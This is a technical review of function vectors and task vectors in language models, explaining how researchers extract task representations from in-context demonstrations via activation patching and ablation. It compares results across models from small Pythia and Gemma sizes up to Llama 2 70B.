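# Function vectors and task vectors in in-context learning, from small language models to 70 billion parameters

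## Background: learning from examples in the prompt, and how it is studied inside a model

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. Given the prompt "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru → Lima, Kenya →", a capable model continues with "Nairobi", even though the prompt doesn't name the task. If the three pairs had matched countries with currencies, the same model would have continued with "shilling". Each input-output pair is called a demonstration, and the final, unanswered input is called the query. A prompt with three demonstrations is 3-shot, and a prompt with none, such as "Kenya →" alone, is zero-shot.

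In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied in-context learning under that name in GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (weights). On TriviaQA, a benchmark of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only a written instruction, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several. They also trained smaller versions, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that demonstrations often helped larger models more. They left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

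In 2023 researchers found that part of a model's internal activity on a prompt with demonstrations represents the task. They could extract that activity as a single vector, a list of numbers, and insert it into a run without demonstrations. The model then often performed the task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) called its version a function vector and tested it in models of 6 to 70 billion parameters. Separate work at the same time introduced a close relative, the task vector. Whether the finding holds for models of every size depends largely on how the finding is defined.

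The phrase "in-context learning" also has a broader sense, which has caused some confusion. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured it on ordinary text as the drop in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token. This drop reflects everything a model gains from a longer context, including the topic and the names of the characters. Researchers studying function vectors use the phrase more narrowly, to mean accuracy on a task that the demonstrations define.

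### The last token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, which has 4,096 entries in a typical model of about 7 billion parameters. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In the example, the last token is the arrow after "Kenya", and its starting vector contains no information about Kenya or capitals. The model computes its next word from this token's final vector, so the layers must add the information needed to produce "Nairobi".

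Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens in between as a running sum, the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. For the last token, in the notation of Todd and colleagues:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_{j=1}^{J} a_{\ell j}$$

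Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at the last token after layer $\ell$, and $h_{\ell-1}$ is its value one layer earlier. The term $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's multilayer perceptron, a block of artificial neurons that works on each position separately, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the $j$th of the layer's $J$ attention heads.

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. A head working at the arrow first computes a "value" vector for every token up to and including the arrow. It weights each token by comparing a "query" vector from the arrow with a "key" vector from the token, then adds up the values in proportion to these weights. An output matrix converts the result from the head's width, often 64 or 128 numbers, to the full width of the stream. A head with most of its weight on "Paris", "Tokyo" and "Lima" would mostly add a blend of information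 from the streams at those three words to the arrow's stream. Everything about the demonstrations that reaches the last position arrives this way, which is why Todd and colleagues searched for the task in the heads rather than in the perceptrons.

After the last layer, the state is the starting vector plus every perceptron output and every head output. All these terms have the same width, so a researcher can record one head's output, average it over many prompts, add the average to the output of a head in another layer, and put the total back into the stream. However, the sum doesn't show how a head affects the answer, because later layers depend on the stream nonlinearly, and a change at layer 9 alters what layers 10 and above compute. Researchers therefore have to measure a head's effect by experiment.

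### Inserting activity and removing it

Being able to read the task from a vector shows only a correlation. To learn whether the model uses that vector, a researcher has to change it and see whether the answer changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, such as "The Louvre is in", and saves its internal activity. They then run it on a second prompt, "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one part of the activity with the saved version, and measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". They repeat this for each part they want to test.

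For in-context learning, the first prompt normally has ten correct demonstrations. The second may be zero-shot, or it may be a shuffled-label prompt, which pairs the same capitals with the wrong countries. If putting one head's saved output into the second run makes "Nairobi" more likely, that output is to some degree sufficient for the task. A transplant, which inserts a function vector or task vector into a run whose prompt does not show the task, is a test of this sort. The effects that patching can detect depend on how the two prompts differ. A head that contributes only "a city name comes next" may do the same under correct and shuffled pairs, and patching between those two prompts will then show little effect from that head.

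Ablation, conversely, tests whether a component is needed. The researcher leaves the good prompt unchanged and disables the component by fixing its output at zero or at its average over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside the network.

Inserting a component's output and ablating the component can lead to different conclusions about its role. Suppose two heads both bring the task to the last position and either is enough. Inserting the output of either one restores the answer, but ablating only one changes nothing because the other still works. If the model needs both heads, ablating either breaks the behaviour, and inserting the output of only one has no effect. Real networks contain versions of the first case. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" heads that become active when a researcher disables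 the usual ones, and cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. A small loss after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component was inactive. Successful insertions can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that a patch can change the answer through components that are normally inactive on the task, and so reveal a route that the model does not ordinarily use.

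Induction heads were the first proposed mechanism for in-context learning. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it and makes that token more likely to come next. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat". The circuit needs two heads in different layers. The first copies information about the previous token into each position, and the second, the induction head itself, uses that information to find the match. Consistent with this, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in models with two attention layers but none in models with one. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, which a model cannot predict from memorised phrases. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that setting all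 induction heads to zero reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting synthetic token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect, so the drop was not simply due to removing that many heads. Induction heads are mostly distinct from the heads that write function vectors.

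### What changes when a model gets bigger

"Scale" usually means the number of parameters, which developers can increase by adding layers, adding heads to each layer, or widening the heads and the stream. The table gives examples from three families, which are sets of models that one developer released together. The figures for Pythia, a family built for research, come from *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) and *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025). The figures for Google's Gemma 2 come from the developers' report, *Gemma 2* (2024).

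| Model | Layers | Heads in total | Width of each head | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 384 | 64 | 0.3 trillion |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 128 | 256 | 0.3 trillion |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 1,024 | 80 | 0.3 trillion |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 1,024 | 128 | 0.3 trillion |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 208 | 256 | 2 trillion |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 672 | 256 | 8 trillion |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 1,472 | 128 | 13 trillion |
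| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 1,024 | 128 | 2 trillion |

Pythia 1B has more than twice the parameters of Pythia 410M, but fewer layers and a third as many heads. Pythia 6.9B is wider than Pythia 2.8B but has the same number of heads. In Llama 3, the sizes reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) imply a constant head width of 128, with 32 heads per layer at 8 billion parameters, 64 at 70 billion and 128 at 405 billion. A statement such as "ten heads carry the task" therefore means different things in different models, since the smallest Pythia has 48 heads in total and Llama 2 70B has 5,120, with 64 in each of its 80 layers.

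Training also varies between model sizes. Google trained the largest Gemma 2 model on more than six times as much text as the smallest. It trained the 27B model from scratch, but trained the 2B and 9B models by distillation, in which a small model learns to match the predicted probabilities of a larger one. In the developers' own trial on a 2B model, distillation raised the average score on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7. Gemma 3's training data also varied, from 2 trillion tokens for the 1B model to 14 trillion for the 27B, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, report 2 trillion tokens for every size. But only the 34B and 70B Llama 2 models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, so the larger models differ from the smaller ones in their attention heads, which function-vector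 research examines.

The Pythia model family comes closest to varying only size. Biderman and colleagues trained all its models on the same data in the same order, although they used lower learning rates (the size of each training step) for larger models. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, so comparisons that reach 70 billion have to use other families, where differences between small and large models may partly come from data, training method or design.

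### Six claims about "the same mechanism"

Olsson and colleagues found that much of what they measured about induction heads and in-context learning changed smoothly from small models to large ones. They thought the simplest explanation was that the mechanism stayed the same, though they graded their evidence as causal in small models and mainly correlational in large ones. Later work gives a reason to ask separately whether the algorithm and its components stay the same. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed the components behind certain behaviours in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the circuit that picks out the indirect object of a sentence, the overall algorithm stayed the same even where individual components changed. Across tasks, the circuits of larger models needed more components.

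For function vectors and task vectors, at least six claims can hide behind the phrase:

1. A transplantable vector exists: one can extract from demonstration prompts a vector that makes the same model perform the task without them. This needs checking model by model. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, worked with up to 36 models from 14 families, between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, and found that success varied widely.
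2. Few heads write it. "Few" may mean a fixed number or a fixed share of all heads, and between 48 heads and 5,120 the two readings part company.
3. It sits at a similar relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 9 of 28 and layer 26 of 80 are both about a third of the way up.
4. It forms in the same way from the demonstrations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, build on a two-stage account: lower layers enrich each demonstration with information from earlier ones, and middle layers then combine the demonstrations at the last token. Their main results are for Gemma 2 2B, with checks on other models.
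5. It is equally strong, in the sense that a transplant restores the same share of the accuracy that the model reaches with demonstrations.
6. The model depends on it equally, so that ablating the heads behind it does the same damage at every size. Yin and Steinhardt, who tested 12 models from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, found that the importance of these heads grew with scale, and they count this against strong versions of the idea that all models share one mechanism.

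The first claim can be true of a model even when the last is false. The vector may work well when transplanted, but disabling the heads that produced it may barely hurt the model's performance when the prompt contains real demonstrations, because other heads carry the same information to the last token.

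## Function vectors and task vectors defined

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) and Todd and colleagues posted their papers on the same day in October 2023. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson copied the entire residual stream at the prompt's last token and called the copy a task vector. Todd and colleagues summed the outputs of a few selected attention heads to make a function vector. Both teams then inserted their vector into a run without demonstrations.

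Later papers do not always distinguish the two terms. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) uses "function vector" for both. The distinction matters because only Todd and colleagues' method can support a claim about particular attention heads, and because a model can respond to one kind of vector and not to the other.

### The task vector

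Hendel and colleagues started from statistical learning theory. There, a learning algorithm uses training examples to choose one function from a fixed family, such as the linear rules $h(x;\theta)=\theta\cdot x$. The parameters $\theta$ specify the chosen function completely, so the algorithm no longer needs the examples once it has $\theta$. Hendel and colleagues asked whether in-context learning works the same way. If $S$ stands for the demonstrations, $x$ for the query and $T$ for the model, their hypothesis is:

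$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the part of the computation that turns the demonstrations into a vector $\theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$, and $f$ is the part that applies $\theta$ to the query. For the equation to hold, $\theta$ must not depend on the query, and $f$ must not read the demonstrations. The transformer architecture guarantees neither condition, because attention heads at the last token can read every earlier token in every layer. A model could find the demonstration most similar to the query and adapt that demonstration's answer, in which case no single $\theta$ would work for every query.

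Hendel and colleagues proposed that the first $L$ layers compute $\theta$ at the final arrow and that the remaining layers apply it. Their test, here with the capitals task, has four steps:

1. Write a prompt with demonstrations that ends in a dummy query, an input other than the one to be answered: "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru → Lima, Chile →".
2. Run the model and copy the state at the final arrow after layer $L$. This copy is the task vector $\theta$.
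3. Run the model on "Kenya →" alone and overwrite the arrow's state after layer $L$ with $\theta$.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the next word is "Nairobi".

The dummy query ensures that $\theta$ contains nothing about Kenya. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query instead, but this performed poorly. Leaving the demonstrations out of the second run prevents the later layers from attending to them. Overwriting the arrow's state deletes any information it held about Kenya, so the later layers have to get that information from the position of the word "Kenya", which the researcher does not modify.

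If $L$ is too small, the arrow's state doesn't yet contain the task. If $L$ is the last layer, the copied state alone determines the next word, and the model answers the dummy query with "Santiago". Hendel and colleagues therefore tried different layers on a development set (examples set aside for tuning) and kept the most accurate one. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) followed the same procedure with eight demonstrations and 50 development queries per task, testing every third or sixth layer. Da Silva and colleagues used five demonstrations and tested every layer.

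Since $\theta$ comes from a single prompt, it may also contain traces of Chile and of the particular demonstrations. To see how much these matter, Hendel and colleagues used different demonstrations and dummy queries to make 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model. Vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks. The vectors evidently contain less of this incidental content than of the task content, though this test can't show that they contain none.

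### The function vector

Todd and colleagues first tested a simpler vector, the layer average. They averaged the last token's state at one layer over many demonstration prompts for a task, then added this average to the state at the same layer in a zero-shot run. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, adding the antonym average at layer 12 produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The average evidently contained the task, but they wanted a vector with a stronger effect, so they looked for the attention heads that bring the task to the last token.

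For each task $t$, they collected a set $P_t$ of 100 ten-shot prompts that the model answered correctly. They recorded the output $a_{\ell j}(p)$ of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ at the last token of each prompt $p$, and took the mean:

$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

The prompts have different demonstrations and queries, so averaging mostly keeps what they have in common. This averaging serves the same purpose as the dummy query in Hendel and colleagues' method.

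The next step measures how much each head matters, using 25 shuffled-label prompts per task. Let $f(\tilde p)[y]$ be the probability that the model assigns to the right answer $y$ on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$. Todd and colleagues ran the model once normally and once with the head's output replaced by its mean from the good prompts. The difference is the head's causal indirect effect on that prompt:

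$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}\mid \tilde p) = f\big(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}\big)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

The name comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's influence passes through something in between. Here the cause is the demonstrations, and the head is between them and the answer. A positive effect means the head's usual output makes the right answer more likely even though the demonstrations are wrong.

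Todd and colleagues then averaged over the shuffled prompts $\tilde P_t$ for each task and over the set of tasks $\mathcal{T}$:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \operatorname*{mean}_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\;\Big[\operatorname*{mean}_{\tilde p\in\tilde P_t}\;\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}\mid\tilde p)\Big]$$

The measurement on GPT-J used 18 tasks, chosen from those on which the model, given ten demonstrations, did better than always guessing the most common answer. With 448 heads and 25 prompts per task, it took 448 × 18 × 25 = 201,600 runs, each with one head replaced. Llama 2 70B would need over eleven times as many runs for the same prompts.

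Finally, they ranked the heads by average indirect effect, took the top few as the set $\mathcal{A}$ (the letter has nothing to do with Hendel and colleagues' learning algorithm), and summed their mean outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j}\in\mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

This is the function vector for task $t$. The set of heads is the same for every task in a given model, and only their mean outputs differ. To use the vector, a researcher adds it to the last token's state at one layer of a new run:

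$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$$

This step adds the outputs of heads from different layers at a single layer. In GPT-J, the chosen heads include one each in layers 8, 12 and 24. Todd and colleagues justify this by noting that every layer reads from and writes to the same residual stream, and they cite earlier work in which swapping adjacent layers changed little. They also tested a version that adds each head's mean output at the head's own layer. In zero-shot runs on six tasks, this version matched the function vector on most, but did worse on English-to-French translation and better on past tenses. On shuffled-label prompts, it matched on all six. Combining the outputs at one layer therefore seems to do little harm to performance, at least in GPT-J.

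### A worked example with three heads

Suppose a model has only three heads, and a researcher wants function vectors for capitals and antonyms, with two shuffled-label prompts for each task. The table shows made-up probabilities of the right answer, first in a normal run and then with one head's output replaced by that head's mean output for the task.

| End of prompt | Right answer | Normal run | Head 1 replaced | Head 2 replaced | Head 3 replaced |
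|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya → | Nairobi | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Peru → | Lima | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| hot → | cold | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| early → | late | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Head 1 has an indirect effect of 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06 on the Kenya prompt and 0.10 on the Peru prompt, so it averages 0.08 for capitals. It averages 0.04 for antonyms, which gives 0.06 across both tasks. Head 3 averages 0.03 for capitals and 0.07 for antonyms, or 0.05 overall. Head 2's small gains and losses average to zero. These invented effects are realistic in size, since the strongest head in GPT-J has an average indirect effect of about 0.053.

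If the researcher keeps two heads, $\mathcal{A}$ contains heads 1 and 3, but if they keep only one, $\mathcal{A}$ contains just head 1 and the antonym vector lacks the head that matters most for antonyms. Li and colleagues avoid this by ranking the heads separately for each task.

Suppose the residual stream is three numbers wide. Head 1's mean output on good capitals prompts is (2, 0, 1), and head 3's is (0, −1, 1). The function vector for capitals is their sum, (2, −1, 2). If the arrow's state in a run on "Kenya →" is (1, 4, 0) at the chosen layer, adding the function vector makes it (3, 3, 2), which still includes the old state. If a researcher instead inserts a task vector of (4, 0, 3), it replaces the old state entirely.

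### How the procedures differ

Da Silva and colleagues write both kinds of insertion as one rule, where $v$ is the inserted vector:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow \alpha h_\ell + \lambda v$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 replaces the old state, as with a task vector, and setting it to 1 keeps the old state, as with a function vector. The multiplier $\lambda$ is normally 1. The layer average falls between the two methods:

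| | Task vector | Layer average | Function vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity recorded | Whole state | Whole state | Outputs of selected heads |
| Prompts used | One, with a dummy query | Many, averaged | 100, averaged |
| Insertion | Replaces the state | Adds to the state | Adds to the state |
| Search | Over layers | Over layers | Over heads, and often over layers too |

When Todd and colleagues added the layer average at layer 9 of GPT-J, zero-shot accuracy on six tasks rose only from 5.5% to 9.5%, while the function vector raised it to 57.5%. The layer average's weakness probably comes at least partly from the method of insertion rather than from a poor representation of the task. Hendel and colleagues replaced the whole state in the same model and kept most of the accuracy that the model reaches with demonstrations. Adding one complete state to another, by contrast, doubles whatever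 the two have in common, and the later layers don't normally receive such a sum. The comparison is loose, because Hendel and colleagues also used different prompts and chose the best layer.

Inserting a vector by replacement deletes everything the earlier layers computed at that position. Addition keeps it, but then the vector's size matters. The sum of a few heads' outputs can be small compared with the state, so Da Silva and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ up to 64. A task vector is less likely to need this adjustment because it is a real state from the same layer and already has a normal size for that layer.

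Both function vectors and task vectors can be computed with or without averaging over prompts. Wang and colleagues compute a function vector by summing the selected heads' outputs on a single prompt, to see how particular demonstrations shape it. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) estimates task vectors by averaging residual-stream states over many sequences.

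In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) choose heads without using the indirect effect. They predict what a head would ordinarily output from its average attention between the kinds of token in the prompt, subtract this prediction from the actual output, and choose the heads with the largest remainders. The remainders work as function vectors, with accuracy comparable to the usual method's, and the selection takes a single forward pass. Yanaka and Yamamoto keep the indirect effect but measure it on zero-shot prompts instead of shuffled ones. A zero-shot prompt lacks the format and the kind of answer that a shuffled prompt still shows, so a head that supplies only these could rank higher under their version. Lists of important heads from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

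### Other vectors with similar names

Hendel and colleagues took the term "task vector" from Ilharco and colleagues, who had coined it for a direction in weight space. To obtain that earlier kind of task vector, a developer fine-tunes a model on a task and subtracts the old weights from the new ones. The result has one entry per weight, so billions in a large model, and adding it to the weights alters the model's behaviour on every prompt. Hendel and colleagues' task vector has 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B and changes one token's state in one run.

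Soft prompts are vectors that a developer trains for a task and places in front of the model's input. Like task vectors, they leave the model's weights fixed, but they require training, whereas the model produces a task vector by reading the demonstrations. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* instead trains task vectors directly, and reports higher accuracy than with extracted ones. A trained vector shows that a single vector can make the model perform the task, but it isn't evidence that the model forms such a vector from demonstrations, which the extraction methods test.

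Steering vectors are a broader class. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) describes the common method, which takes the difference between a model's activations on contrasting prompts and adds it during a later run. Researchers often use this to change a general trait, such as truthfulness or a tendency to flatter the user. The subtraction removes what the contrasting prompts share. A standard function vector is made without this subtraction, since Todd and colleagues use the shuffled-label prompts only to choose heads. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of prompt for making steering vectors. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of what was intended. Vectors from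 different prompt types also often pointed in different directions.

"In-context vectors" come from demonstrations, like task vectors, but are computed from differences between activations, like steering vectors. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025) describes them as the first principal component of those differences, meaning the direction along which the differences vary most.

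### Do the two methods capture the same thing?

Some overlap between the two vectors follows from how they are computed, since the state after layer $L$ includes the outputs of all heads up to that layer. When Hendel and colleagues copy this state, they copy the outputs of any FV heads in those layers, along with much else, but not the outputs of FV heads in later layers. Experiments are needed to establish whether the shared part makes both vectors work.

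Li and colleagues tried both methods on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using prompts that mark each question with "Q:" and each answer with "A:". With either method, the vector restored the task well when it came from the colon just before the answer, and mostly failed when it came from other formatting tokens. When a prompt asked for several unrelated answers in a row, such as an antonym followed by the maker of a product, the influence of both kinds of vector faded after the first answer. Li and colleagues conclude that the methods extract similar kinds of representation.

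However, they could not get function vectors to work on Gemma 3, where task vectors worked well. They suspect that the residual stream in these models grows so large in later layers that the function vector would need scaling up. If so, the failure comes from how the vector is inserted, and the selected heads may still encode the task.

Yanaka and Yamamoto compared function vectors and task vectors on GPT-J and Qwen3-4B. They used antonyms and two harder tasks: finding the negating word in a sentence, and finding the part of the sentence that it negates. In "I do not call customer service often", the negating word is "not" and the negated part is "call customer service often". Both kinds of vector worked for antonyms and for the negating word, where accuracy reached about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. Accuracy on the negated part was much lower, between 0% and 50% for both. Yanaka and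 Yamamoto tested only sentences that the models handled correctly with ten demonstrations, so the low accuracy wasn't simply due to the models being unable to do the task. The similar results for the two kinds of vector are consistent with a shared representation, but they would also appear if some tasks were hard to compress into any single vector.

However, task vectors did better than function vectors on the negated part and were more effective at later layers. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the whole state may contain more abstract information about the task than a few heads do. Alternatively, replacing the state may help because it overwrites what earlier layers have computed, which adding a vector can't do.

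Da Silva and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the idea that the two vectors are interchangeable. They ran both methods on the same 11 tasks and compared base models with versions trained further, for example to follow instructions. On average, function vectors worked better in the further-trained models than in the base models, while task vectors worked worse. Part of the gap may again come from the procedures, because for function vectors the researchers could tune the number of heads and the strength as well as the layer.

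All three comparisons measure the vectors' effects after insertion, so they can't fully separate the effect of a vector's content from the effect of how it is inserted. A cleaner test would insert both kinds of vector in the same way, at matched sizes. For now, the evidence favours a partly shared representation of the task, but one method's failure in a particular model is only weak evidence about whether the other will work there.

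## What a transplanted vector makes a model do

Todd and colleagues ran their main tests on six tasks: giving a word's antonym, capitalising a word, naming a country's capital, translating English into French, putting a verb into the past tense and making a noun plural. They added each task's function vector to the last token's state at one layer, about a third of the way up the model, and checked whether the most probable next token was right. They used GPT-J, Llama 2 70B and GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI. The table shows average accuracy over the six tasks.

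| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot plus vector | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Accuracy is higher on shuffled-label prompts because they still show the format and the kind of answer expected. If every demonstration ends in a capital city, the prompt already indicates that the answer should be one, and the vector only has to supply the link between country and capital. In GPT-J, even the layer average reached 79.5% on shuffled-label prompts, compared with only 9.5% on zero-shot prompts.

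On 34 further tasks, the function vector brought GPT-J to 46.1% accuracy on zero-shot prompts and Llama 2 70B to 74.2%. On prompts with shuffled labels, they reached 80.4% and 93.0%. In many of these tasks, the answer is an item already in the prompt, such as the last word of a list or the one colour among several animals. The vector had little effect in GPT-J on a few tasks, including synonyms, naming an athlete's sport and judging whether a film review is positive.

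For the six main tasks, Todd and colleagues kept only queries that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations. Accuracy with demonstrations is therefore 100% on these queries, and GPT-J's 57.5% with the vector is a little over half of that. The filter prevents a vector from failing merely because the model can't name a capital, but it could also have left only the easy queries. They therefore repeated the zero-shot test in GPT-J on all queries. Accuracy hardly changed, with slight drops on a few tasks.

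They also scored only the first token of each answer, so a model that begins a long name correctly and then goes wrong still gets credit. The scoring can also be too strict, since it accepts only one answer per query. For "advertisement", the expected French word was "publicité", but the vector also promoted the beginning of "annonce", another valid translation.

Hendel and colleagues tested task vectors on 18 tasks with single-token answers, in seven models from 2.8 to 30 billion parameters: three sizes of Pythia, GPT-J and three sizes of the original LLaMA. The models averaged 10–20% accuracy without demonstrations, and a task vector raised this to about 80–90% of the accuracy they reached with demonstrations. These figures come from the best layer, while those in the table come from one preset depth, so the two aren't directly comparable.

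The average also combines tasks with very different results. With the task vector, Pythia 2.8B converted capital letters to lower case perfectly, but translated English into Spanish correctly only 26% of the time, compared with 76% with demonstrations. Pythia 12B did better with the vector than with demonstrations at giving the next letter of the alphabet, scoring 96% compared with 76%. Da Silva and colleagues' later survey of 36 models found much more variation between models too.

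Both founding papers used simple tasks, and Yanaka and Yamamoto point out that most later work has also used tasks that are easy to infer and need only one output token. Li and colleagues found some limits when they tested other tasks on Gemma 3 models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. A single task vector was enough for a model to produce several words of output if the words belonged together, as in some tasks that repeat one operation or rearrange a list. But models given a task vector did badly at counting the colours or fruits in a list of three words. Even when the vector came from a prompt with 32 demonstrations, it recovered less than half of the accuracy that the demonstrations gave, at all three sizes. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which a vector at one token may not capture.

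### Does the 70B result show an effect of size?

Llama 2 70B has almost twelve times as many parameters as GPT-J, and its function vectors raised zero-shot accuracy by 76 percentage points, compared with 52 for GPT-J. The difference may not be due to size alone, because the two models come from different families and Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, about five times the 402 billion used for GPT-J.

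GPT-NeoX has more than three times GPT-J's parameters and was trained on a similar amount of text, 472 billion tokens, yet its accuracy with the vector was almost identical. That would fit an explanation based on training data rather than size, although one pair of models can't establish it. The procedure also differed slightly between models. Todd and colleagues summed the outputs of 10 heads in GPT-J and 100 in Llama 2 70B, and the filter selected a separate set of queries for each model.

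Essentially the same method produces a working vector in models of 6, 20 and 70 billion parameters, but this comparison can't show how much of the stronger effect in the largest model comes from size. The three Llama 2 models offer a better comparison, since Meta trained them on the same number of tokens. Todd and colleagues describe the zero-shot results in that family as largely consistent across sizes.

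### When the vector and the demonstrations disagree

A zero-shot transplant shows that a vector can replace the demonstrations, but not that the model relies on such a vector when the demonstrations are present, because later layers could still attend to them directly. Hendel and colleagues tested whether the model relies on the vector by giving it demonstrations of one task and inserting the task vector of another.

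Suppose the demonstrations map each letter to the next one in the alphabet, and the inserted vector comes from a task that converts letters to capitals. For the query "g", a model whose later layers work from the demonstrations should answer "h". If those layers work from the vector, the answer should be "G". Hendel and colleagues tried three such pairs:

| Task in the demonstrations | Task of the inserted vector | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, no vector | Accuracy on the vector's task, after insertion |
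|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To upper case | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Present to past tense | Present tense to "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The models mostly followed the vector. Inserting it overwrites the last token's state, including whatever that state contained about the demonstrated task. The demonstrations can then affect the answer only through what later layers still collect from them, which was evidently not much for these three pairs. The scores of 77% and 78% are harder to interpret, because the demonstrations may have kept some influence or the vector may have been imperfect, as it often is in zero-shot runs. The share of answers that still followed the demonstrations would help to decide between these explanations, but the published scores cover only the vector's task.

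### New templates, sentences and answer formats

If a vector represents the task itself, it should work in prompts that look different from the ones it came from. Todd and colleagues extracted vectors from prompts that label each input "Q:" and each output "A:", then inserted them into prompts with 20 other templates, such as "Input: … Output: …". This raised GPT-J's average zero-shot accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%, and its accuracy with shuffled labels from 32.3% to 76.2%. Todd and colleagues consider these results similar to those with the original template, though they are 17 points lower in the zero-shot case and 15 points lower with shuffled labels. The results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 17 points in the zero-shot case.

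In the next test, the prompts were ordinary sentences, such as "The word 'x', means", and an answer counted as correct if it appeared within the next five tokens. For antonyms, adding the vector raised accuracy from below 3% to between 46% and 68% on all five sentences. Even when the sentence was "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J with the vector produced an antonym 53% of the time, completing the sentence for "injure" with "heal".

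How well a vector worked depended on the wording of the prompt as well as the task. The past-tense vector scored 67% after "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" but only 16% after "When I think of x, I usually". The English-to-French vector sometimes affected more than the translated word. After translating "knight" as "chevalier", GPT-J went on writing in French. Todd and colleagues added the vector again at every new token in these tests, which probably made the model more likely to continue in French.

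Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested templates on a larger scale, with 12 tasks, eight templates per task and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Moving a vector to a new template usually lowered accuracy only slightly. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on antonyms was 74% whether or not the template changed, while English-to-Spanish translation fell from 83% to 66%. These results are weaker evidence for portability than they look, because every template contains a word that identifies the task, as in "The opposite of X is", so the vector has less to supply than in a bare zero-shot prompt. Nadaf also computes "function vectors" differently, by subtracting the average state without demonstrations from the average state with them, so the resulting vectors are closer to steering vectors.

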